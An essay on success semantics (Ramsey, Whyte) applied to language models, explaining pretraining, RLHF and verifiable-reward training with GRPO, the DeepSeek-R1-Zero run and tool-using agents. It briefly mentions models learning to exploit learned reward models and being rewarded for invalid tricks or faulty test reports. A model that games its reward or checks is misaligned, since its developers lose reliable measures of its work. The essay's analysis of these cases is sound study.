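# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and success-based accounts of belief

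## Success semantics and what a text predictor lacks

Success semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about the content of beliefs, meaning what a belief represents as being so and hence what would make it true. On these theories, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. Philosophers developed the idea for people and animals, who act on the world and get what they want or fail to. Large language models are an awkward case because, in the first stage of training, they learn only to predict text. Philosophers disagree about whether that stage, or anything developers add afterwards, gives a model states that count as beliefs.

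### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In his contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore, he considered a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because it has had unpleasant experiences with them. One can say that this chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them. Ramsey suggested that usefulness connects the avoidance with poison. Avoiding the caterpillars saves the chicken from illness if they are poisonous, but only makes it miss a meal if they are harmless. So the avoidance is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. More generally, Ramsey proposed that when a condition p is necessary and sufficient for certain actions to be useful, one might call those actions a belief that p, and the belief is true if p, that is, if the actions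 are useful.

The definition covers what the avoidance is good for but not how the chicken acquired it, although the example includes a history of bad meals. It also applies only to the chicken's kind of belief, which Ramsey then set aside because his real subject was the beliefs that people express in words. For those he gave a different account, in which a thinker has a feeling of belief towards a combination of names. Even in that account, he held that the importance of believing lies in its causes and effects. He saw no reason to want a feeling of belief towards the right sentence, except that the effects are more often satisfactory.

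J. T. Whyte turned the remark about the chicken into a general theory in a 1990 paper called "Success Semantics". He proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action caused jointly by the belief and any desire will fulfil that desire. Nanay (2012) notes in *Success semantics* that this was a large extension, since Ramsey had meant his proposal for some simple beliefs and Whyte meant his for all beliefs. Applying success semantics to a language model, which processes only words, relies more on Whyte's extension than on Ramsey's remark.

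Suppose Anna believes the unlabelled jar on her shelf holds salt. She wants to season a soup, so she adds a spoonful from the jar. That would work if the jar held salt, but also if it held stock powder, so judging from this desire alone, her belief could equally be that the jar holds something savoury. On an icy morning she wants to stop people slipping on her front step, so she scatters some of the jar's contents there. Sand would have worked on the step but ruined the soup, and stock powder would have done little for the step. Salt works for both. As we add further desires, such as curing a piece of fish, the range of contents that would make all her actions succeed narrows towards salt, which is why the principle needs "any desire".

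"Jointly" matters because the belief produces no behaviour without a desire. When Anna wants to sweeten her tea, the same belief that the jar holds salt makes her reach past it. Wanting a well-seasoned soup also would not send her to that jar unless she believed something about it.

To state the principle formally, let S(B, D) be the set of possible situations in which the action that belief B and desire D jointly cause would fulfil D. The truth condition of B is the set of situations that belong to S(B, D) for every desire D. Dokic and Engel (2004) make the same point without symbols in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, where they say that the results of action change with the desire, while the truth condition is what stays constant in the world whatever the agent's goal.

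They also warn against misreading the principle. It explains why a belief has the truth condition it has, but it does not define truth. It concerns the actions to which the belief would lead, so a false belief that happens to lead to success once is no objection to it. It applies only to full beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not, and stays at home to avoid the risk of a wet picnic, gets what she wants whether or not it rains, so we cannot infer the content of her half-belief from the success of her staying in.

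Whyte's principle explains the content of beliefs in terms of desires, so it needs an account of desire that does not depend on belief. Critics have also objected that an action can fail because of a person's other beliefs or because of obstacles she never considered. Applying the principle to a language model raises a more basic difficulty, since it is unclear what would count as the model's actions or as their success.

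### What pretraining rewards

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "statistical relationship" might become the three tokens "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*).

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Developers feed the model passages from a very large collection of existing text. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The error, called the loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The program then adjusts the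 model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. The result, before any reward-based training, is called a base model. To get text out of a base model, one picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the model again.

The loss depends only on agreement with text that already exists. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while, so people go on writing as before. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Polish geography, though its answer would still be just as good a prediction of what people write.

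We can apply Ramsey's test to whatever internal state makes the model produce "Warsaw". By the standard of pretraining, that output is useful if writers tend to put "Warsaw" in that place. Success semantics can therefore still give the state some content, but that content seems to be about words, and it is connected to Poland only because what people write usually matches the facts.

In pretraining, a model's outputs also never affect its later inputs. If it gives most of its probability to "Kraków" where the text has "Warsaw", its next prediction is still based on "Warsaw". In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) finds the same in supervised learning generally, where every training example also comes with its correct output. His main example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Labelling one picture a panda doesn't change the next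 picture. Pretraining has both features, though its correct outputs come from the text itself rather than from human labels.

Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for its actions and each action affects the situation it faces next. Such a system can learn to take an action that brings no reward now but makes a larger reward available later. On his account, this ability is enough to make the system an agent, and AlexNet is not one.

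Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a similar point about language models in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. When Patel offered next-token prediction as an example of a goal that these models have, Sutton answered that it was not a goal because it does not change the world. A base model in use does take its own earlier tokens as input, so its output affects it in a limited sense. But pretraining scored the model only on predicting the next token of somebody else's text, never on how well it coped with its own output. Nothing in pretraining corresponds to the illness a chicken suffers after eating a poisonous caterpillar.

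### The argument against belief, and where it stops

Much of the debate about language models concerns whether they represent the world at all. In a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually replies in place of one of the correspondents. The intuition is that the octopus cannot represent the coconuts mentioned in the messages, however apt its replies. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues grant that a language model's internal states may represent the world, and consider an argument that the states of a purely pretrained model would still not be beliefs.

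The argument starts from the observation that different kinds of mental state have different standards of correctness. If a woman imagines that she is head chef at a French restaurant, her imagining is not defective merely because she isn't. But if she believes it, her belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen, since truth is the standard for belief. A pretrained model's only task is to give probabilities that match the distribution of tokens in its training data. The standard for its internal states is whether they contribute to the right probabilities, not whether they are true, so the argument concludes that none of them is a belief.

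Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to a model that has built a world model, an internal representation of the world and of the people who produce the text. This representation might well be true, and its truth might well help with prediction. But a simpler, less accurate representation might fit the data better, and it would then serve its purpose despite being false.

One could reply that a system can hardly predict text so well without keeping track of what is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the hypothesis that language models represent whether sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful in many contexts. Williams also allows that a pretrained model might use a representation of real geography to work out which text is probable. For instance, it might imitate a writer who knows little geography by starting from the actual capitals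 and introducing plausible errors. Experiments are needed to establish whether any particular model works this way.

Hofweber and colleagues can accept all of this, since they argue that truth would then be a means to prediction and not the standard the states are judged by. But being a means is probably not what disqualifies it. The chicken's avoidance is also a means, to staying well, and on success semantics truth matters to belief because it helps actions succeed. A better reason for their conclusion is that truth helps a text predictor only through the text. A chicken that is wrong about caterpillars suffers whatever other chickens do, but Poland's change of capital does not raise a predictor's loss until writers catch up. Where most writers share a mistake, the model that expects the mistake has the lowest loss.

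*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), like *Are Language Models Rational?*, raises doubts about the pretrained core. It applies theories of mental content to the part of a language model that captures the distribution of words and reaches a negative verdict, then argues that theories of linguistic meaning offer better prospects.

Hofweber and colleagues point out that the argument, even if correct, does not automatically cover models that developers have trained further. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a separate reward model on those ratings, then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn more reward. Raters may favour answers that are helpful or concise, and they may also favour true ones. If they favour true answers, training selects internal states partly for their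 contribution to truthfulness, and truth can become part of what those states are supposed to achieve.

The same might hold of a model that sees the world through a camera, or of one whose developers chose its training text for being true. Text that was mostly true by luck would not be enough, because the question is what the model's states are for. Williams reaches a similar view of RLHF by asking which features of an output caused training to reinforce or discourage it. In pretraining the cause is the probability of the words, while in RLHF it can be that an answer was false or made no sense.

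Hofweber and colleagues caution that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be as close a connection to truth as belief requires. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) appears to address part of this worry. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it as a modification of RLHF that replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of tests for computer code. The program scores each answer without a rater's opinion, although people still choose the problems and supply the known answers and tests. Even Sutton, in the interview with Patel, accepted that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

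On Ramsey's and Whyte's approach, belief requires a link between internal states and success. The question is whether this further training gives a model's states that link, and how much a modest stage of reward after pretraining can change. The stage may seem decisive, because the model's outputs now succeed or fail by something other than their likeness to existing text. It may equally seem trivial, because the model already gained most of its knowledge and skill by predicting text, and the reward may do little more than increase the frequency of some outputs the model could already produce.

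## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

RLVR trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Training makes attempts that pass the check more probable and those that fail less probable. How closely this ties the model's internal states to success depends partly on what determines the changes to its parameters. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

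### One training step

Suppose a rather weak model is training on the problem "Simplify 16/64", for which the training data give the reference answer 1/4.

The training program first has the model write a group of complete attempts, commonly 8 or 16. Each attempt is a trajectory, with reasoning followed by a final answer. The attempts differ because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

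A program then extracts the final answer from each trajectory and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For coding tasks, the program runs the code against tests instead. Neither check evaluates the reasoning that came before.

The purpose of training is to make the average reward as high as possible. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

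J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, o for a trajectory the model writes in response to a training problem, and y for that problem's reference answer. R(o, y) is the reward, and E is the average over problems and trajectories. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, J is the model's chance of passing the check on a random training problem.

The check is an ordinary program with a yes-or-no result, so the training program cannot work out directly how a small change in a parameter would change the reward. It estimates this by comparing the attempts with one another. GRPO gives each trajectory an advantage:

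Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the trajectory's reward, m is the mean reward of its group, and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose two of eight attempts reach 1/4. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

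Finally, the program updates the parameters. For every token in every trajectory, it finds the direction of change in the parameters that would make that token more probable at that position, and multiplies it by the trajectory's advantage. So it pushes up the probability of tokens in the two right attempts with a weight of 1.73, and pushes down the probability of tokens in the six wrong attempts with a weight of 0.58. Each step changes the parameters only slightly. The model then attempts new problems with the updated parameters, and the cycle repeats.

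The full GRPO objective also caps the gain from moving the probabilities away from what they were when the model wrote the attempts, and it penalizes differences from a reference copy of the model. Some variants leave out this penalty.

### How the group affects the update

The same right answer can receive a large advantage, a small one or none, depending on how the other attempts turned out. For groups of eight:

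| Right attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and the advantages count as zero. The rewards therefore contribute nothing, though the penalty for drifting may still move the parameters slightly.

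Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. Leaving the restraints aside, they prove that the update for one problem equals

s × (average direction favouring the right attempts − average direction favouring the wrong attempts)

The factor s is greatest when half the attempts succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts will all have the same result with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. This happens in less than 1 per cent of groups of eight for a problem the model solves half the time, compared with about two-thirds for one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that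 44 per cent of groups of eight would produce no update.

They also use the result to compare two popular variants. DAPO discards the unanimous groups. Dr. GRPO omits the division by s, so the strength of its update becomes s² and very hard or very easy problems count for less.

In all three, a success affects training only in comparison with failures. In GRPO, for example, once the model always solves a problem, further successes on it no longer strengthen whatever produced them, and if the model never solves the problem, it has no successes to learn from. The chicken in Ramsey's example, by contrast, could presumably go on benefiting from avoiding caterpillars however reliable the habit became.

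### Comparison with the next-token loss

The next-token loss and GRPO produce updates of the same form, although their objectives look very different. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both updates as a sum over tokens, in which each term is the direction that makes a token more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for every token when a model trains on existing text, and in GRPO it is essentially the advantage, apart from the restraints.

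Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differs from pretraining in that the model generates the tokens it is trained on, rather than taking them from other writers, and the tokens' weights depend on a check and can be negative. In pretraining, a page that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 and a page that simplifies it to 1/5 both receive a weight of 1. The next-token loss lowers a token's probability only because a different token appeared in that place, never because the token led to a bad result.

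Developers often use the two kinds of update one after the other. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a research agent trained first on example transcripts with the next-token loss, and then with GRPO. The first stage computes the loss only on the agent's own tokens, leaving out the instructions and tool replies.

We can see what a GRPO update is causally sensitive to by changing one part of the example at a time. If thousands of web pages gave the answer as 1/5, pretraining would favour that answer, and the model might try it more often during reinforcement learning, but those attempts would still get no reward. If a clerical error changed the reference answer to 1/5, however, attempts that answered 1/5 would be rewarded instead of correct ones. If we replaced the reasoning in a successful attempt with nonsense but kept its final answer, the reward and the advantage would stay the same,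 and the update would reinforce the nonsense.

An RLVR update therefore depends on whether the model's output passed, which a pretraining update never does. It depends on the truth about 16/64 only through the reference answer. If the people who compile the answers take care to get them right, RLVR is still more closely connected to the facts than pretraining is, because it doesn't reinforce mistakes merely because they are common.

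In RLVR, unlike in pretraining, a model's outputs also affect its later inputs. The model continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the attempt. A token that earns no reward itself, such as one that starts a re-check of the working, can also make a reward at the end more likely. Butlin's account of agency requires the ability to learn actions of this kind, and RLVR seems able to teach them.

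### Credit over a whole trajectory

The check produces one result for a whole trajectory, which may contain thousands of tokens. The basic form of GRPO gives every token in that trajectory the same advantage, regardless of what each token contributed.

One of the two successful attempts at 16/64 might divide the top and bottom by 16, while the other crosses out the 6 in each number and leaves 1/4. The second method is invalid and gives the right answer by luck, but its tokens get the same +1.73. A failed attempt might correctly reduce the fraction to 8/32 and then to 4/16, but write 1/5 at the end. Its two correct steps get the same −0.58 as the final mistake.

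Much of this evens out over many problems. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 when the answer is 1/2, so the trick soon starts failing the check. The updates for a problem, averaged over enough groups and without the restraints, point in the direction that increases the model's chance of passing the check. Roughly, a step becomes more likely over time only if attempts that include it pass more often than attempts that continue differently from the same point. The combined effect of many updates can therefore depend on whether a step helped, even though no single update shows that it did.

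This works only if the bad step leads to wrong answers on some of the training problems. Crossing out the shared digit also gives correct results for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A model trained only on these fractions and 16/64 would receive as much reward for the trick as for proper division.

The averaging also becomes less efficient as attempts get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of work on this problem, Zhang (2026) reports that a typical attempt takes about 500 tokens for simple maths problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Tasks with tools often take 100,000 tokens or more. If a wrong tool call on the third turn makes such a task fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for any one action is roughly a hundred times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. Some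 agents trained in this way settle into repetitive behaviour.

Researchers have tried to assign credit to smaller parts of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and it did better than rewarding the outcome alone. But the update then depends partly on that model's scores. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, uses the original check instead. It stops partway through an attempt, samples several new continuations from that point and counts how many pass. This estimates the chance of success from that point, so credit can go to the steps that raised it. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses the model's attention patterns to identify the tokens that seem to have driven the answer, and gives those tokens more of the reward or penalty.

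These methods matter for success semantics because the theory concerns what a particular belief contributes to an action's success. Standard GRPO measures such contributions only indirectly and on average. A method like VinePPO comes closer to measuring the contribution of a single step, but that step is a stretch of text, not an internal state.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

The method became widely known through a training run that DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes an AI researcher calling R1 "quite influential" for that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

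The run began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually teach a base model to imitate worked examples before applying any reward. DeepSeek skipped that step because it hypothesized that human examples might limit the ways of reasoning the model would explore. It prompted the model only to give a reasoning process and then an answer, each between its own markers.

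The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to using the markers, both checked by simple rules. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, the model being trained learns to exploit them over a long run. It also left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. It took roughly 198 hours on 512 graphics processors.

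DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The average score for single attempts rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to about 90 per cent.

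Some of the test questions may have appeared in the pretraining text in reworded form, since DeepSeek's filter removed only close matches. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the model also scored 88.1 per cent on a 2024 Chinese mathematics contest held after the cutoff date for the base model's training text.

The model's attempts became much longer during the run, although it was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare until about step 8,000. Checking one's work presumably spread because attempts that included it passed more often. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at around step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit. The model had also already seen the elements of this behavior in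 pretraining. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models.

The reward ignored readability and language consistency, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced performance on coding problems.

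### Extension to long tasks with tools

DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. It also received little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking those tasks took too long. By 2026, researchers were widely applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to both tool use and software engineering.

The training step is broadly the same, but a trajectory now consists of many turns. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. At the end, the check usually examines the state of the environment rather than a written answer. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), for example, a model trained with GRPO interacts with a simulated customer, and its reward depends on the state its actions leave the system in.

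*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes 403 office and computer tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. Successful attempts typically take 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. A program checks the result, such as the contents of a file the agent had to produce, against a list of conditions. The reward can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. Partial credit makes it less common for every attempt in a group to get the same reward, because failed attempts can meet different numbers of conditions.

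Partial credit can also extend the method to tasks with no exact check. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns written instructions into a checklist and has a language model judge each item. For example, an instruction might set the number of bullet points, require the name of a certain city and forbid a certain word. A response that meets two of these three requirements earns two-thirds of the reward. However, the reward then depends on a judge's opinion again, much as in RLHF.

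For software engineering, *Li²SAO* (2026) gives each attempt its own isolated copy of a code repository and allows up to 300 turns within an hour. To save time, the training system can update the model's parameters during an attempt, so the version of the model that finishes a task may differ slightly from the one that started it.

Building enough environments is now a large part of the work. *ToolVerse* (2026) automatically converts descriptions of tools into working programs that a model can call. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model for scientific work, describes 804 environments built from 2,042 distinct tools, with tasks whose outcomes can be checked by running a program.

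Distinguishing one action from another matters more in long tasks. *ToolVerse* replaces GRPO's single advantage with one that accounts for separate turns. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) argues that training should also distinguish reasoning tokens from action tokens. It also describes an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds situations that recur across several attempts and compares what the model did each time.

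Sutton objected to calling next-token prediction a goal because it does not change the world. An agent in one of these environments can delete a file or move an appointment, and it then has to work with the consequences. The environments are mostly simulations or isolated copies, but the reward depends on the effects that the model's actions have within them.

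## Whether reward can stand in for desire

Whyte's principle explains the content of a belief through the desires it helps to fulfil. Nothing in a language model is obviously a desire, and the nearest thing to one in RLVR is the reward. To judge whether reward can stand in for desire, we need to know what makes a state a desire for one thing rather than another. Whyte's 1991 paper "The Normal Rewards of Success" addresses this question.

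### The circle

The natural account of desire mirrors the account of belief. On this account, a desire is for whatever the actions it motivates would bring about if the beliefs behind those actions were true. Together the two accounts are circular, because the content of beliefs depends on the content of desires and vice versa.

The principles for belief and desire can't determine whether Anna believes her jar holds salt or sugar. Her belief about the jar leads her to use it when she is making soup and when her front step is icy. Suppose we say she believes it holds sugar. By the principle for desire, she then wants sugary soup and a sugary step, since her actions would produce those things if the jar held sugar. And since her actions would fulfil those desires only if the jar held sugar, the principle for belief confirms that she believes it does. The same reasoning works equally well for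 salt.

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics: Motivations, Problems, and Solutions*, considers two ways of accepting the circle. The first is to define belief and desire together, by their joint role in producing behaviour. He objects that this gives us only two kinds of state that combine to cause actions, and doesn't settle which kind is belief. The second comes from Dokic and Engel, who think the circle is harmless if we have independent evidence of what someone believes or wants. Shojaeenejad replies that success semantics would then be a guide to attributing beliefs, when it was meant to explain what gives them their content. His reply is stronger for language models, because people dispute whether these models want anything.

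### Whyte's basic desires

Whyte looked for desires whose content does not depend on beliefs. Bertrand Russell had suggested that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But Chandler notes in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (2006) that a glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, even though the hungry person did not want sour milk.

Whyte therefore added a reinforcement condition. On his account, a state D is a basic desire for an outcome O if O would stop D from influencing behaviour, and in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat what led to O when D next occurs. Someone who finds a restaurant open at midnight will probably go back the next time she is hungry at that hour. A disgusting video might also take away her appetite, but she will not look for another one when she is next hungry. If a person drinks a cup of tea and wants more, Whyte says a new desire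 has replaced the old one.

Because this definition uses the word "would", the reinforcement never has to happen. A desire that nobody has yet fulfilled can therefore still have a content.

Whyte hoped that basic desires would give content to the beliefs they work with, and that those beliefs would then give content to further desires, such as a desire to be cremated, whose fulfilment cannot reinforce anything. Chandler argues that the second step fails. Under Whyte's principle for belief, we can work out a belief's content only if we know the contents of all the desires it could combine with. If a belief combines only with basic desires, it can't give content to any others. If it combines with others too, we need to know their contents first.

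In Shojaeenejad's version, each new level of desires takes its content from the beliefs of the level below. This might answer Chandler if early contents can be rough and later levels refine them, much as Anna's further desires narrowed down what she believed about the jar.

### Cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte saw two problems with his definition. Suppose a woman wants real cherries and eats imitation ones she can't tell from real ones. Her desire goes away, and she becomes more likely to buy from the same shop, so the definition implies that imitation cherries were among the things she wanted. Now suppose she is paralysed and someone forces real cherries down her throat. She gets what she wanted, but she has done nothing that could be reinforced.

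He responded that a desire is for what would satisfy it in this way under normal conditions. He defined normal conditions as those that would still hold however much the agent's perception improved. With a sharper sense of taste, the woman would notice the imitation cherries, and they would stop satisfying her. He rejected defining "normal" as "usual" because mistakes can be usual. He also rejected defining it as "conditions in which only the real thing satisfies the desire", because that would assume the content he was trying to explain.

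Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular too, because we have to know what someone wants before we can say what would improve her perception. Shojaeenejad considers a reply on Whyte's behalf, that an improvement is an ability to tell more things apart. But the ability to tell microscopic events apart is irrelevant to wanting cherries, and we pick out the ability to tell real cherries from imitations because we already know what she wants. He adds that a more sensitive palate might change her desire, so that she wanted only one variety. Appealing to better perception also doesn't resolve the case of the force-fed woman.

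Shojaeenejad and his supervisor, Howard Nye, repair the account by starting from inclinations towards the agent's own internal states, such as a cherry-like taste. Real and imitation cherries both produce the taste, so both fulfil the inclination. The agent needs no belief about whether she has got what she wanted, so an infant can have such an inclination. If a scientist produced the taste by stimulating her brain, there would again be no behaviour to reinforce. But Shojaeenejad argues that the taste would still tend to reinforce behaviour, because if pressing a button had brought it on, she would have become more likely to press the button. A desire for real cherries arises at a later level, with the help of beliefs about what causes the taste.

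### Reward and Whyte's two conditions

Whyte's definition requires an outcome that reinforces what led to it and ends an internal state. RLVR meets the first requirement fairly well, since a successful attempt becomes more probable when others in its group fail. When every attempt in a group passes, none is reinforced, but Shojaeenejad's treatment of the stimulated brain might cover this case, since each success would have been reinforced if some of the others had failed.

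It is much harder to find anything in the model that goes away as a desire does when it is satisfied. The verifier checks the answer after the model has finished writing, and only the training program receives the result. The woman at the midnight restaurant stops looking for food because she has eaten, but the model stops writing in the same way whether its answer is right or wrong.

Whyte's "would" also raises a problem. At any time in a person's life, a good meal would make her more likely to return to the place that served it. But once developers release a model and stop changing its parameters, getting 16/64 right no longer reinforces anything in it. If the model's desires depended on reward, it would lose them on release. Counting the check and the training program as parts of the agent would put the reinforcement inside it, but the reinforcement would still happen only while the developers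 kept training, and passing the check would still not end any drive.

The repair makes the fit worse, because it makes desires depend on the agent's internal states, while the reward in RLVR comes from outside the model. On Whyte's original version, whatever passes the check gets reinforced. If a clerical error has changed the reference answer to 1/5, that wrong answer is reinforced, like an imitation cherry. Sharper perception in the model would not help, because the fault is in the check. We can define a better check without circularity only by appealing to what the developers wanted.

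Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give a more general reason to look beyond the reward itself. They compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from a preference between ways of behaving. In GRPO, for example, giving rewards of 10 and 5 instead of 1 and 0 would leave every advantage the same, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Only the way a right-or-wrong check ranks attempts matters, and the people who wrote the check decided that ranking. So the reward expresses a preference, but it seems to be theirs and not the model's.

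### Goals stated in the prompt

An instruction in the model's input is a better candidate for desire than reward is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes agents that repeatedly call a language model to pursue goals stored as ordinary text. Park and colleagues built a well-known example in 2023, a simulated town of 25 characters. One character, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event, according to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*

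Text of this kind plays much of the role that desire has in Whyte's account. It stays in place while the agent works, it combines with information about the situation, and changing it changes what the agent does with the same information. For example, a coding agent given the same file will act differently if asked to make a function faster than if asked to document it. Varying the text therefore provides the variety of goals that Whyte's principle uses to narrow down a belief's content.

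Taking the goal from the prompt also avoids the circle, in a way. The words in the prompt have their ordinary English meaning whatever the model believes, so we can say what would fulfil the goal before we say anything about the model's beliefs. But English words mean what they do because of what people believe and intend, which success semantics was supposed to explain. Relying on those meanings seems acceptable if the question is only whether a model has beliefs, and if human desires have some foundation of their own, such as inclinations towards tastes. It means giving up Whyte's ambition of explaining content from scratch for the model.

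Developers can teach a model to follow instructions without RLVR, but RLVR adds a connection with outcomes. It rewards attempts that achieve the goal stated in the prompt, across many prompts with different goals. This strengthens whatever makes the model's output depend on the stated goal in ways that tend to achieve it.

Such a goal may not be a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates desire with feeling and thinking in certain ways as well as acting. Someone who wants tea but can't have it yet will typically still feel the urge to get some. Warren Quinn's 1993 example of Radioman raises the same doubt. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees nothing good in their being on. According to the slides, Butlin used this case in a 2024 paper to argue that representing a goal is not enough for desire. On his view, the agent must also use the goal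 in practical reasoning and acquire its goals through a process that tends to make them coherent. The characters in the simulated town don't meet this last condition, because their designers simply gave them their goals.

The dispute in the slides is about whether language agents have wellbeing, and success semantics requires less than that. Radioman may have no reason to turn on a radio, but we still know what counts as success for him, so we can learn where he believes the switch is by watching where he reaches. A stated goal can likewise define success for a model and let us infer its beliefs from its behavior, even if nothing matters to the model.

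### A learned drive to finish the task

Training might also produce an internal state that keeps the model working until a task is done. A coding agent may run the tests, read the failures, edit the code and repeat this until every test passes. If such a state drives this behavior, it comes closer to Whyte's definition than the reward does, because success ends the state and, during training, also reinforces the steps that led to success.

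Strictly, however, the report of success ends the drive, so a faulty test program that printed "all tests passed" would end it too. Shojaeenejad describes a similar case, in which an investor sends money to a fraudulent service and is satisfied by the rising numbers on her screen. We could treat this as he treats cherries, and say that at the lowest level the drive is for a report of success to appear in the model's input. The model's states could then represent the code through what causes such reports. This drive would still fail the reinforcement condition after release, unless we counted the reinforcement during training.

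It is hard to tell whether a model has such a drive or only a habit of running tests and editing. Psychologists face the same problem with rats. Abel and Ho describe experiments that remove the reward from a familiar place, for example by moving the water in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, they count that as evidence that it represented a goal. One could tell a coding agent halfway through a task that the user has already fixed the bug, and see whether it stops. Stopping would suggest that its behaviour depended on the outcome, though it might also have learned to stop whenever it reads a message like that.

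### Instrumental value and agency

Butlin starts from action rather than desire, using Fred Dretske's account, on which an action is behaviour that thought controls. For example, a bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, the state is now a belief that there are red pellets in front of the bird, and the pecking is an action.

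Butlin objects that AlexNet, the image classifier, meets the same conditions, since it learns to produce the label "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. He therefore also requires the ability to learn actions whose benefits come only later, which he calls sensitivity to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the learning, and the learning must serve to bring about some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

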